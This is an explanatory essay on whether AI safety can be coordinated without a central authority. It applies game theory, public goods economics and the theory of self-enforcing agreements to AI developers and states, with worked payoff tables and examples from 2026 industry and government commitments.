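# Can AI safety be coordinated without a central authority? The evidence from theory, experiments, history and the AI industry

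## What it means to coordinate AI safety without a central authority

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. People might misuse a system to break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or a system might behave in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Many organisations in many countries work on AI safety, and nobody directs them all. Social scientists have long studied problems like this under the name of collective action. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) explains that the term covers cases where the outcome depends on the actions of different people with different interests.

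### Who contributes, and who commands

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They have the most influence because they decide how to train a model, how long to test it and whether to release it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes how these companies increasingly set out their responsibilities in voluntary commitments, transparency reports and safety frameworks (documents in which a company states which dangers it will test for and how it will respond). Each company writes its own framework, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks vary substantially.

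Independent evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit, test AI models. University researchers study how models fail and publish what they find. Several governments run institutes that develop and carry out tests, and these institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Standards bodies write the technical specifications that let laboratories compare results.

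None of these can give orders to all the others. The European Union can bind companies that sell in its market, and any state can pass laws for firms in its territory, but most of the international frameworks offer only voluntary guidance. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

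A central authority can set binding rules for every actor that matters and punish those who break them. A coordinating body convenes the actors, gathers information or writes standards, but cannot compel anyone. One institution can be either, depending on how it uses its powers. The US government could in principle legislate for the developers on its territory. It instead acted as a coordinating body with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it published in September 2026 and six companies signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. On 3 December officials met the signatories and settled dates with them, including the end of the year for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

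### Companies without a regulator, states without a world body

Discussions of AI races often treat two questions as one: whether companies can keep to safe practices without a regulator enforcing them, and whether states can do so without a world body enforcing them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, reports races purely between companies, between companies backed by states, and directly between states.

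The difference matters because companies have a possible central authority and states do not. Congress can pass a law if voluntary restraint fails among American developers, but no legislature governs both the United States and China. Political scientists call the problem between states the security dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), drawing on Robert Jervis's 1978 work, explains that each state has reason to arm whatever the others do, and that all would gain from restraint but nobody can enforce an agreement. A national law could therefore end a race among domestic firms and leave the international one unchanged. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes one step for companies within democratic countries, with government support, and a separate one for democratic and authoritarian governments, where he expects verification to be harder.

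### Public goods and free riding

If a company publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, nobody can stop rivals from using the method, and one rival's use leaves no less of it for the others. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and a low risk of world-scale war as examples. Satellite networks are not public goods because their owners can exclude people, and ocean fish stocks are not because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others.

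Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues expect it in AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The same holds for a state that is protected by its neighbours' spending. If this is right, companies and states will do some safety work, because some precautions are worth their full cost to whoever pays for them, but they will do too little.

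### Two games

Game theory can model the problem with two developers, A and B. Each can cooperate by taking the time safety needs, or defect by skimping on safety to get ahead. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each developer. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Albert Tucker introduced with a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
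|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) describes the stag hunt as a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and must choose without talking. Changing only the reward for defecting alone in the table above, from 5 to 2, turns that game into a stag hunt.

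| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A defects** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Now A wants to cooperate if B cooperates, and to defect if B defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone.

The two games call for different remedies. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. In the stag hunt, A gets 3*p* on average from cooperating and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. The players therefore need assurance, such as inspections or a record of kept promises, to raise *p* above that threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 5*p* + (1 − *p*) on average from defecting, which is more than the 3*p* from cooperating even when A is certain that B will cooperate. Assurance therefore doesn't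 help, and somebody has to change the payoffs. For example, a fine of 3 on every defector cuts the 5 to 2 and the 1 to −2, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever B does. Collecting such fines is the role of a central authority, so parties without one must find another way to make defecting worse than cooperating.

The usual view is that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies this view to the 2026 calls to slow development. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield reached the same conclusion in 2019 for any case where responsible development costs extra, according to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023). In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue instead that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a stag hunt, because it risks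 war, loss of control and the end of constitutional government even for the winner. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, which is why they think verification can be far from perfect. But that conclusion depends mostly on the 10, which is an assumption.

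*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the dilemma as advocates of racing see it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks.) In that version, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while its rival races. The paper cuts the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense, because a state still never does worse by racing. Racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the value of racing alone falls further, below that of mutual restraint.

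Developers may also fail to coordinate because they see nothing to gain from it. In the experimental game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are both unsafe do better in any single round than two who are both safe. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and an agreement to be safe would leave both players worse off. The game becomes a dilemma only because risk builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect a payoff of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Both therefore do better being unsafe together until the risk passes about 13%, and a developer who thinks the risk is lower than that has no reason to seek an agreement.

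So the game depends partly on what the players believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two rival states. If both think losing control would do little harm and they are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome. If they expect more harm, they face a problem of trust, and if they expect still more, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Evidence of danger can therefore deter racing to some extent, as a fine would, provided the players believe it. But they may not all believe it at the same time, so a developer who sees a stag hunt may be facing one who sees a deadlock.

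### The main positions

The most optimistic view is that norms and competition for reputation can spread safe practice by themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". Companies can adopt safety techniques that others publish, and good practice attracts staff. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take an interest "almost without fail". This evidence is a chief executive's account of his own strategy. He no longer treats the mechanism as sufficient, and in the same essay he calls for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

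Others think companies or states will keep a voluntary agreement if each can check that the rest are keeping it. In his September essay, Amodei treats embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a company, as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. For states, Katzke and Futerman point to data centres too large to hide, backed up by auditors and whistleblowers. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the idea some theoretical support in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, even purely profit-seeking firms may restrain themselves if the risk of disaster is high enough, and restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. But checking only assures each party that the others are complying. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking the agreement even when the others keep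 it, so checking helps only if a party that gets caught faces consequences.

Some people hold that only binding law or a world body can coordinate AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of shutting down frontier AI development, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes this passage in order to dispute it. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which Roussel and colleagues describe, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* makes a milder proposal, a treaty with protocols for the most urgent problems. These proposals differ more than they seem to, because a treaty without an enforcer is still an agreement among equals, who must find their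 own reasons to keep it.

Some people worry that any strong central body would itself be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever ran a single national superintelligence project would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who object instead that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of firms already in the lead. The coup argument applies fully to an authority that builds the technology but much less to one that only inspects and forbids, a difference that people who cite the argument against regulation tend to overlook.

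Few people hold any of these views in its pure form. De Neufville, summarising a review he wrote with Seth Baum, sorts the remedies into government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation (of the kind Elinor Ostrom documented among users of fisheries and irrigation systems), and finds that none solves every collective action problem on AI.

### What would count as success

Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a better measure of successful coordination than a signed declaration or a year without an accident. In the model, the safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady rate. The firm furthest ahead sets the capability frontier. Danger arises only when the frontier is above the threshold, and it affects everyone.

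For coordination to succeed, contributors must do enough safety work to keep the threshold rising, and dangerous actors must hold back. Blomquist and colleagues' argument about free riding concerns how much safety work the contributors will supply. Average restraint is a poor measure of whether dangerous actors are holding back, because ten careful developers achieve little if an eleventh pushes the frontier past what anyone can control.

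Both things must happen in time, because even a sincere agreement can fail if it comes too late. In the model, a pause only lets safety catch up, and systems already above the threshold remain dangerous until it does. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, and the firms race for one year from a level start, they must stop for a full year before the danger is gone. If safety advances at a quarter of that speed, they must stop for three years.

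Nobody can measure the real threshold, so we have to judge by indirect signs: whether spending on safety rose, whether the least willing party also held back, and whether the change came before the harm. A fair comparison sets voluntary coordination against an authority that could actually exist, since regulators also act late and miss things.

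## The economics of public goods: which safety work gets done voluntarily

Economists have a rule for how much of a public good a group should pay for. Bread makes a useful contrast. A shopper buys loaves until one more is worth to her just what it costs, and nobody else's valuation counts because nobody else eats it. Everybody enjoys the same unit of a public good, so everybody's benefit counts. The group should keep adding units until the benefits of one more, summed over all members, equal its cost. Paul Samuelson gave this rule its mathematical form in 1954. For a group of *n* members it reads

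MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first member, and MC is what that unit costs. The textbook chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* puts the condition in terms of marginal rates of substitution, meaning the amount of some private good (money, say) that each person would give up for one more unit.

A member who decides alone stops paying once its own benefit falls to MC, so the group ends up with too little.

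Suppose five developers can each pay for safety work. A unit costs its provider 1 and is worth 0.4 to each of the five, including the provider. The social return is 2.0, twice the cost, but the private return is only 0.4, so a developer that pays for a unit loses 0.6. If each developer provides one unit, each ends up with 2.0 − 1 = 1.0. If one drops out, it gets 1.6 from the other four units and pays nothing, while the other four end up with 0.6 each. Each developer does better by not paying, whatever the others do, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

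If the five developers instead split the cost of every unit equally, each would pay 0.2 for something worth 0.4 to it, so all five would want to buy it. But splitting the cost requires an agreement, and each developer would do better still if the other four signed and it did not.

### Who pays without being made to

The economist Mancur Olson generalized this to groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless the group is quite small, or unless coercion or some other special device makes them. Ostrom writes that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name is misleading for frontier developers, because there are few of them and Olson exempted small groups.

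He had three reasons for thinking that group size matters. In a larger group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit. It is also less likely that a few members will gain enough to pay for the good on everyone's behalf. And larger groups cost more to organise.

A member will pay for a unit alone if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the cost. In the example, a unit costs 1 and brings the group a benefit of 2.0, so a developer would need more than half of the benefit, and each has only a fifth. If one developer had 60%, a unit would be worth 1.2 to it, and it would pay without waiting for the others. They would then benefit without paying, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large member can't easily get them to contribute by threatening to cut its own contribution, because it would suffer most from the cut and the threat is hard to believe.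 The group also still gets too little, because the large member stops paying when the others would still gain from more.

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might do this for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect everyone else. They add that powers acting separately may make the AI race worse.

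In what Olson called an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but members notice whether the others contribute. Such a group may get the good, but only with some coordination. In a latent group, nobody notices what any one member does, so nobody has a reason to contribute. Frontier developers probably form an intermediate group for work that outsiders can see, such as published research. They are closer to a latent group for hidden work, such as how carefully a company tests a model that only its own staff use. For Olson, what members notice depends on the information they actually have, so disclosure could make developers more like an intermediate group for some of this hidden work.

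Olson's remedy for latent groups was the selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member contributed. In the example, any reward worth more than 0.6 per unit to the provider would be enough.

### How contributions combine

So far, the group's safety has been the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. The group may get only the smallest contribution, as when each member guards one stretch of a wall, or only the largest, as when one member's success is enough for everyone.

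The economist Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to states and asked how many of them have to cooperate. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives his examples. One country could build a system to deflect an asteroid, while eradicating polio requires every country to act. Slowing climate change requires action by the large emitters but not by tiny ones such as Monaco. Another case is a threshold good, which yields nothing until contributions reach a certain total.

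| How contributions combine | What the group gets | Who must cooperate | What to expect from voluntary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total | Most of the large contributors | Too little, with those who gain most paying for the rest |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Everyone | A high or a low level, depending on trust and on the least willing member |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | One capable member | One member pays, or each waits for another |
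| Threshold | Nothing until the total is large enough | Enough members to reach the total | Just enough contributors, or none |

In the weakest-link case, a developer gains nothing by free riding, because the others' effort can't make up for its own. Suppose the protection that five developers share equals the effort of the least careful one, and raising it by one unit costs each developer 1 and is worth 1.5 to each. If four have made the effort, the fifth gains 0.5 by joining them, whereas nobody gets the 1.5 if it holds back. The game is a stag hunt, so the developers need confidence that the others will make the effort more than they need fines. Hirshleifer found that groups fall less far short of the efficient level with weakest-link goods than with goods that depend on total effort, and further short with best-shot goods, which depend on the largest single effort. *An Experimental Evaluation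 of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that support this.

That reassuring result depends on the members being alike. If the fifth developer values the improvement at only 0.5, it won't pay 1, so the other four have no reason to pay either, even though the five together would gain 6.5 for a cost of 5. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which applies these types to computer security, derives the general rule that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* finds that when members know only their own costs, several outcomes are possible and even the best is inefficient.

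The four willing developers could still pay the fifth to take part. They gain 0.5 each, or 2.0 together, and the fifth needs only a little more than 0.5 to change its mind. Anomaly reports that Barrett makes a similar argument about states. If one failed state can spoil an effort that needs every state, the others have a reason to help it become stable.

Who moves first also matters. In Varian's two-player model, when the result depends on the weakest link, a player who visibly acts first leads both to the best outcome they could reach voluntarily, because the second player will match any effort that is worthwhile for it. When the result depends on the sum of their efforts, the first player may instead do nothing and leave the whole job to the second. A company that tightens its practices before its rivals therefore encourages them to do the same if safety depends on the weakest company,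 but gives them a chance to free ride if it depends on total effort.

Only the largest effort counts toward a best-shot good, so each capable member is tempted to wait for another to act. How much worse this is than when everyone's efforts add up depends on costs. In Varian's model the outcome is the same in both cases, because effort has a constant unit cost and one player does all the work.

A threshold good is provided only if enough developers contribute. Suppose a shared testing facility needs three payments of 1 and is worth 1.5 to each of the five developers, including those that don't pay. If two others have committed, a developer gains 0.5 by being the third. If nobody else has committed, it would lose its money by paying, and if three others have, it can use the facility for free. So the group may end up with three payers or none, and the five may disagree over which three should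 pay.

### Sorting AI safety work

A **published alignment method** (a technique for making a model do what its makers intend) is close to a best-shot good, because once one team finds a method that works, finding it again adds little. Blomquist and colleagues classify advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) the same way, and conclude that it makes sense to concentrate resources on a few hard problems. But research builds on earlier research, so lesser contributions are still useful. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) uses the term "better shot" for situations between a sum and a pure best shot, which seems to fit here. One rich laboratory or government could supply much of this work alone.

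**Evaluation tools** are harder to classify. A good test for one danger is a best-shot good, but covering all the dangers is an aggregate effort, because it takes many tests from many people. A shared standard also has something of a threshold, because people can use it to compare models only after enough developers adopt it. Blomquist and colleagues treat assessment standards as an aggregate effort, like phasing out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules.

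**Incident reports** most closely match the example of the five developers. Each report adds to what everyone knows, but only the company that files it faces the embarrassment and any lawsuits. Without a reward or requirement, we should expect companies to file too few reports, perhaps especially about the worst incidents, which are the most embarrassing.

**Protection of model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a weakest-link good. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so a thief who wants a model of a certain strength needs to break into only the least secure company that has one. Each company has a strong commercial reason to guard its own weights, so voluntary protection should be considerable. But a company counts its own losses from a theft, which may be far smaller than the harm the thief could do to others.

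**Restraint in training dangerous systems** also depends on the least willing party, but Hirshleifer's optimism doesn't apply here. A company with poor security only saves some money, while a developer that trains a dangerous system when its rivals hold back may gain a commercial or military lead. Unless it fears the danger more than it values that lead, it will want to be the only one to train such a system, and paying it not to may be expensive.

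### One careless developer among ten

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure in a given year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all ten avoid a catastrophic failure that year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.6%.

Now suppose one of the ten has a 20% chance of failure. The chance that all ten avoid failure is 0.99⁹ × 0.80, or about 73.1%, so the risk of a catastrophe rises to about 27%. If the nine careful developers halve their own risks to 0.5%, the total falls only to about 23.5%. Even perfect safety at all nine would leave a 20% risk. Reducing the careless developer's risk to 1%, the same as the others, would cut the total back to 9.6%.

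This is one of the in-between cases that Cornes calls "weaker link", where everyone's care matters but the least careful developer's matters most. Under Hirshleifer's rule, only the worst developer would count. The 9.6% figure assumes that developers fail independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed method, fewer than 9.6% of years would be catastrophic, but several developers would tend to fail at once.

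The risk of disaster rises with the number of developers. If each has a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, twenty developers together have about an 18% chance, even if none is careless. Varian finds something similar when group members differ in how hard they find it to make an effort. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, which helps when the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and someone who finds it very hard, which hurts when the outcome depends on the weakest effort. So new frontier developers could bring both more safety research and a higher chance of disaster.

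### Why a free method may go unused

Publishing a safety method saves other developers the cost of discovering it, but using it may still cost them money. Extra checks take time and computing power, and a model that refuses dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that customers would have paid for. If using the method costs a developer 1 and brings it a benefit of 0.4, the developer won't use it, even though the method itself is free. One laboratory can therefore supply a discovery to everyone, but whether other developers use it depends on their own costs and benefits.

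Competition adds to the cost of taking care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a company that cuts its safety testing to release sooner. This improves its expected market position and worsens its rivals', so they cut testing too. All of them end up in much the same positions as before, but with less safety than they would have liked. Part of the cost of care is therefore a loss of market position, which disappears if every developer takes the same care. If care costs a developer 1 when it acts alone, and 0.7 of that is lost position, care costs each developer only 0.3 when all of them adopt it. The group therefore has more to gain from an agreement than the cost of acting alone suggests, but each developer still has the same incentive to break it.

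But safety work can also bring private benefits, which give companies a reason to do it voluntarily. Customers may prefer a reliable model, careful companies may face fewer lawsuits, and, if Amodei's account of his recruits is right, some talented people choose their employer partly for its safety practices. These are selective incentives in Olson's sense, because only the company that does the work receives them.

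Grey and Segerie ask why drug companies, which also compete to reach the market first, rarely race to cut safety. They credit strict approval rules, heavy liability, damage to reputation, and the preference of patients and doctors for proven medicines. AI developers face little or no approval process for most uses, liability law is immature, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. I don't think the drug industry offers much support for voluntary action, because a large part of the pressure to be safe comes from regulators and courts.

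Liability rules also have to suit the type of good. Varian shows that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, it is enough to make the member who can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the harm to the others. When safety depends on the weakest link, full compensation backfires, because everyone's care is necessary and a member who expects to be compensated has no reason to take care. Courts then need a negligence rule, which sets a standard of care and makes only those who fall below it pay. Even a good rule is limited in a catastrophe, because no company can pay damages larger than its assets.

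Companies also gain much more privately from some kinds of safety work than from others. A customer notices when a model makes mistakes in her accounts, but she is unlikely to notice a slightly lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to build a weapon. Grey and Segerie warn of "safety washing", in which companies publicise commitments while cutting corners on testing. This is to be expected if companies are rewarded for what outsiders can see.

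We can't determine from the theory alone whether the private benefits are large enough. The 0.4 in the example is invented. If it were 1.1, every developer would willingly pay for the unit alone, and if it were 0.1, the unit would be worth only 0.5 to all five together, so they would be right not to buy it. Grey and Segerie describe the pressure to cut safety without measuring how much time or money safety work takes. Developers could measure some of this themselves, for instance by recording how long a set of tests delayed a release. The benefit is much harder to estimate because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the work, which developers disagree about.

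### Where the framework strains

Blomquist and colleagues examine how well the idea of a global public good fits AI safety, and they distinguish the good from the means of supplying it. Safe and controllable AI protects people everywhere, but computing power, research money and expert staff are not public goods, because one laboratory's use of them leaves less for another. International statements also differ on what the public good is. The 2024 Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, emphasises safety protocols and verification, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same month emphasises shared scientific understanding. People who agree that AI safety is a global public good may therefore want to pay for different things.

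The paper first warns that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that can do the most about it may feel less responsible. It suggests starting locally, as American regulators did when they tightened domestic nuclear safety after the accident at Three Mile Island. Those improvements later contributed to international standards. This approach seems sound for dangers that first appear on a small scale, but it offers little against a danger that is global from the start.

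Safety research can also make AI more capable. Better interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) might help overseers but might also help a rival build a stronger system, so a state may prefer to keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms among the work that is fairly easy to separate from capabilities. Alignment research and improvements in reliability are harder to separate. This probably skews companies' voluntary work toward safety research that also improves their products, because they have the strongest commercial reason to fund it. Others might also most regret companies sharing this research.

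A company that expects to give away its discoveries may also make fewer of them. The paper proposes trusted intermediaries, or selective disclosure that shares the main safety principles while protecting sensitive details. Either would let the discoverer keep some of the reward but would make the discoveries less of a public good.

Finally, poorer countries may see safety requirements as slowing their development. The same objection in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but not equal burdens. When safety depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, exempting poorer countries might make little difference, since most of them train no frontier models. But for a weakest-link good such as the protection of model weights, an exemption becomes dangerous as soon as a powerful model is stored in an exempt country.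 Other countries may then do better to pay for that country's security than to argue over who should pay.

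## The theory of agreements that nobody enforces from above

The theory of self-enforcing agreements starts from the fact that parties who will deal with each other again can make future cooperation depend on cooperation now. For example, a rich country that gives a poorer one money for security has no court to turn to if the money is spent on something else, but it can stop paying the next year.

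### The weight of the future

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by defecting. Now suppose A and B play repeatedly, with no known last round. In each round, a player gets 5 points for defecting alone (T, the temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (R, the reward), 1 for mutual defection (P, the punishment) and 0 for cooperating alone (S, the "sucker's" payoff). Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. If *w* is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

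Both players follow a rule called the grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets

R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R/(1 − *w*)

A player who defects gets T once and P from then on:

T + *w*P + *w*²P + … = T + *w*P/(1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A cheater gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so cooperation holds if the later rounds together count at least as much as the first.

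Milder punishments sustain cooperation only if players are more patient. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone facing that rule can alternate between cheating and cooperating, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This scores more than steady cooperation unless *w* is at least two thirds.

### Slow detection and decisive leads

Nobody can retaliate against cheating they haven't noticed. If it takes the other side *k* rounds to notice, the cheater collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

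*w*ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When *k* is 4, *w* must be at least 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives an equivalent condition for two states in continuous time. In this model, neither state would gain by cheating if both could detect and answer a violation instantly.

The weight also falls if the game might end. Suppose each round has a chance *h* of ending the game with a permanent win for one side, regardless of who has cheated. Retaliation next round matters only if there is a next round, so the effective weight is *w*(1 − *h*). The last column of the table shows how large *h* can be before cooperation breaks down when *w* is 0.95.

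| Rounds before the other side notices cheating | Lowest weight that sustains cooperation | Highest tolerable chance per round of a decisive win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.6% |

Quick detection therefore leaves room for a good deal of uncertainty about the future, and slow detection leaves almost none.

Cheating might also produce the decisive win. Suppose one round of cheating gives the cheater a chance *q* of winning permanently, which is worth 5 a round for ever, and that the usual punishment follows if the attempt fails. Cooperation then requires *w*(1 − *q*) to be at least 0.5. Once *q* is above one half, no amount of patience is enough. This is the main reason to doubt that repetition can restrain an AI race, because the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a state that expects its lead to protect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum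 doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance. If they are right, *q* is small, but governments would also have to believe this for cooperation to hold.

A known last round does more damage to cooperation, at least in theory. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon thinks this matters little in practice, because small changes to the set-up can keep defection from spreading back this way. For example, the players may not both know when the last round is. People disagree about when an AI system might give someone a decisive lead, but if they all think it is close, *w* is low even though nobody knows the date.

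### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's *How to Promote Cooperation* concludes from mathematical analysis and two computer tournaments that reciprocity can keep cooperation stable among egoists without a central authority if the future matters enough. He invited people to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and one that moved at random. Tit for tat won both the first tournament, which drew 14 entries, and the second, which drew 63.

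Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated when its opponent defected, it cooperated again once its opponent did, it was not designed to outscore its opponent, and it was simple. In the second tournament, players did not know how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect at the end.

The original tournament code is lost, but the programs for the second tournament survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in 63% of the runs. A related but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced another winner.

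The other entries also suited tit for tat, because its first victory was well known by then and many entrants wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In a tournament of 272 strategies without such errors, most of the top strategies had been trained by computer. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

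If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident stops them. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Borufsen's program included a way to escape this pattern. In an agreement between AI developers, an inspector's false alarm could set off the same kind of feud. The parties could agree to overlook a first violation, but a deliberate cheater would then get extra rounds of cheating before anyone retaliated, much as with slow detection.

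### Possible is not the same as likely

The mathematics supports a much broader claim than Axelrod's. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that, under fairly general conditions, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Game theorists call this a folk theorem because versions of it circulated before anyone published one. The paper also shows that players can come close to such payoffs in a long game that eventually ends, if they are slightly unsure what kind of opponent they face.

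In the example, each developer can guarantee itself 1 a round by always defecting. Permanent cooperation gives each of them 3, so patient players can sustain it. But they can also sustain an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects every other round, which gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5. B accepts this because the alternative is 1 a round. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

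Rasmusen (1992) sums up the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible without an enforcer, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation in a particular case or to expect the terms to be fair.

Some of the equilibria also rest on threats that the players would rather not carry out. Under the grim trigger, one defection leaves both players with 1 a round from then on, when they could agree to cooperate again and get 3. If A expects them to do that, A has much less to fear from cheating. Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if it survives this temptation to forgive and start again.

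### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

Another difficulty with many countries is that each can stay out of the treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce. In one of its two models, countries decide whether to sign. The other is a repeated game with a renegotiation-proof treaty.

The second approach is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a country's effort costs it 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country makes the effort alone. Countries that sign a treaty choose what is best for them as a group, so they make the effort only if there are at least three of them, because two would pay 2.5 each for a benefit of 2. With ten countries in the world, the payoffs are:

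| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | (no outsiders) |

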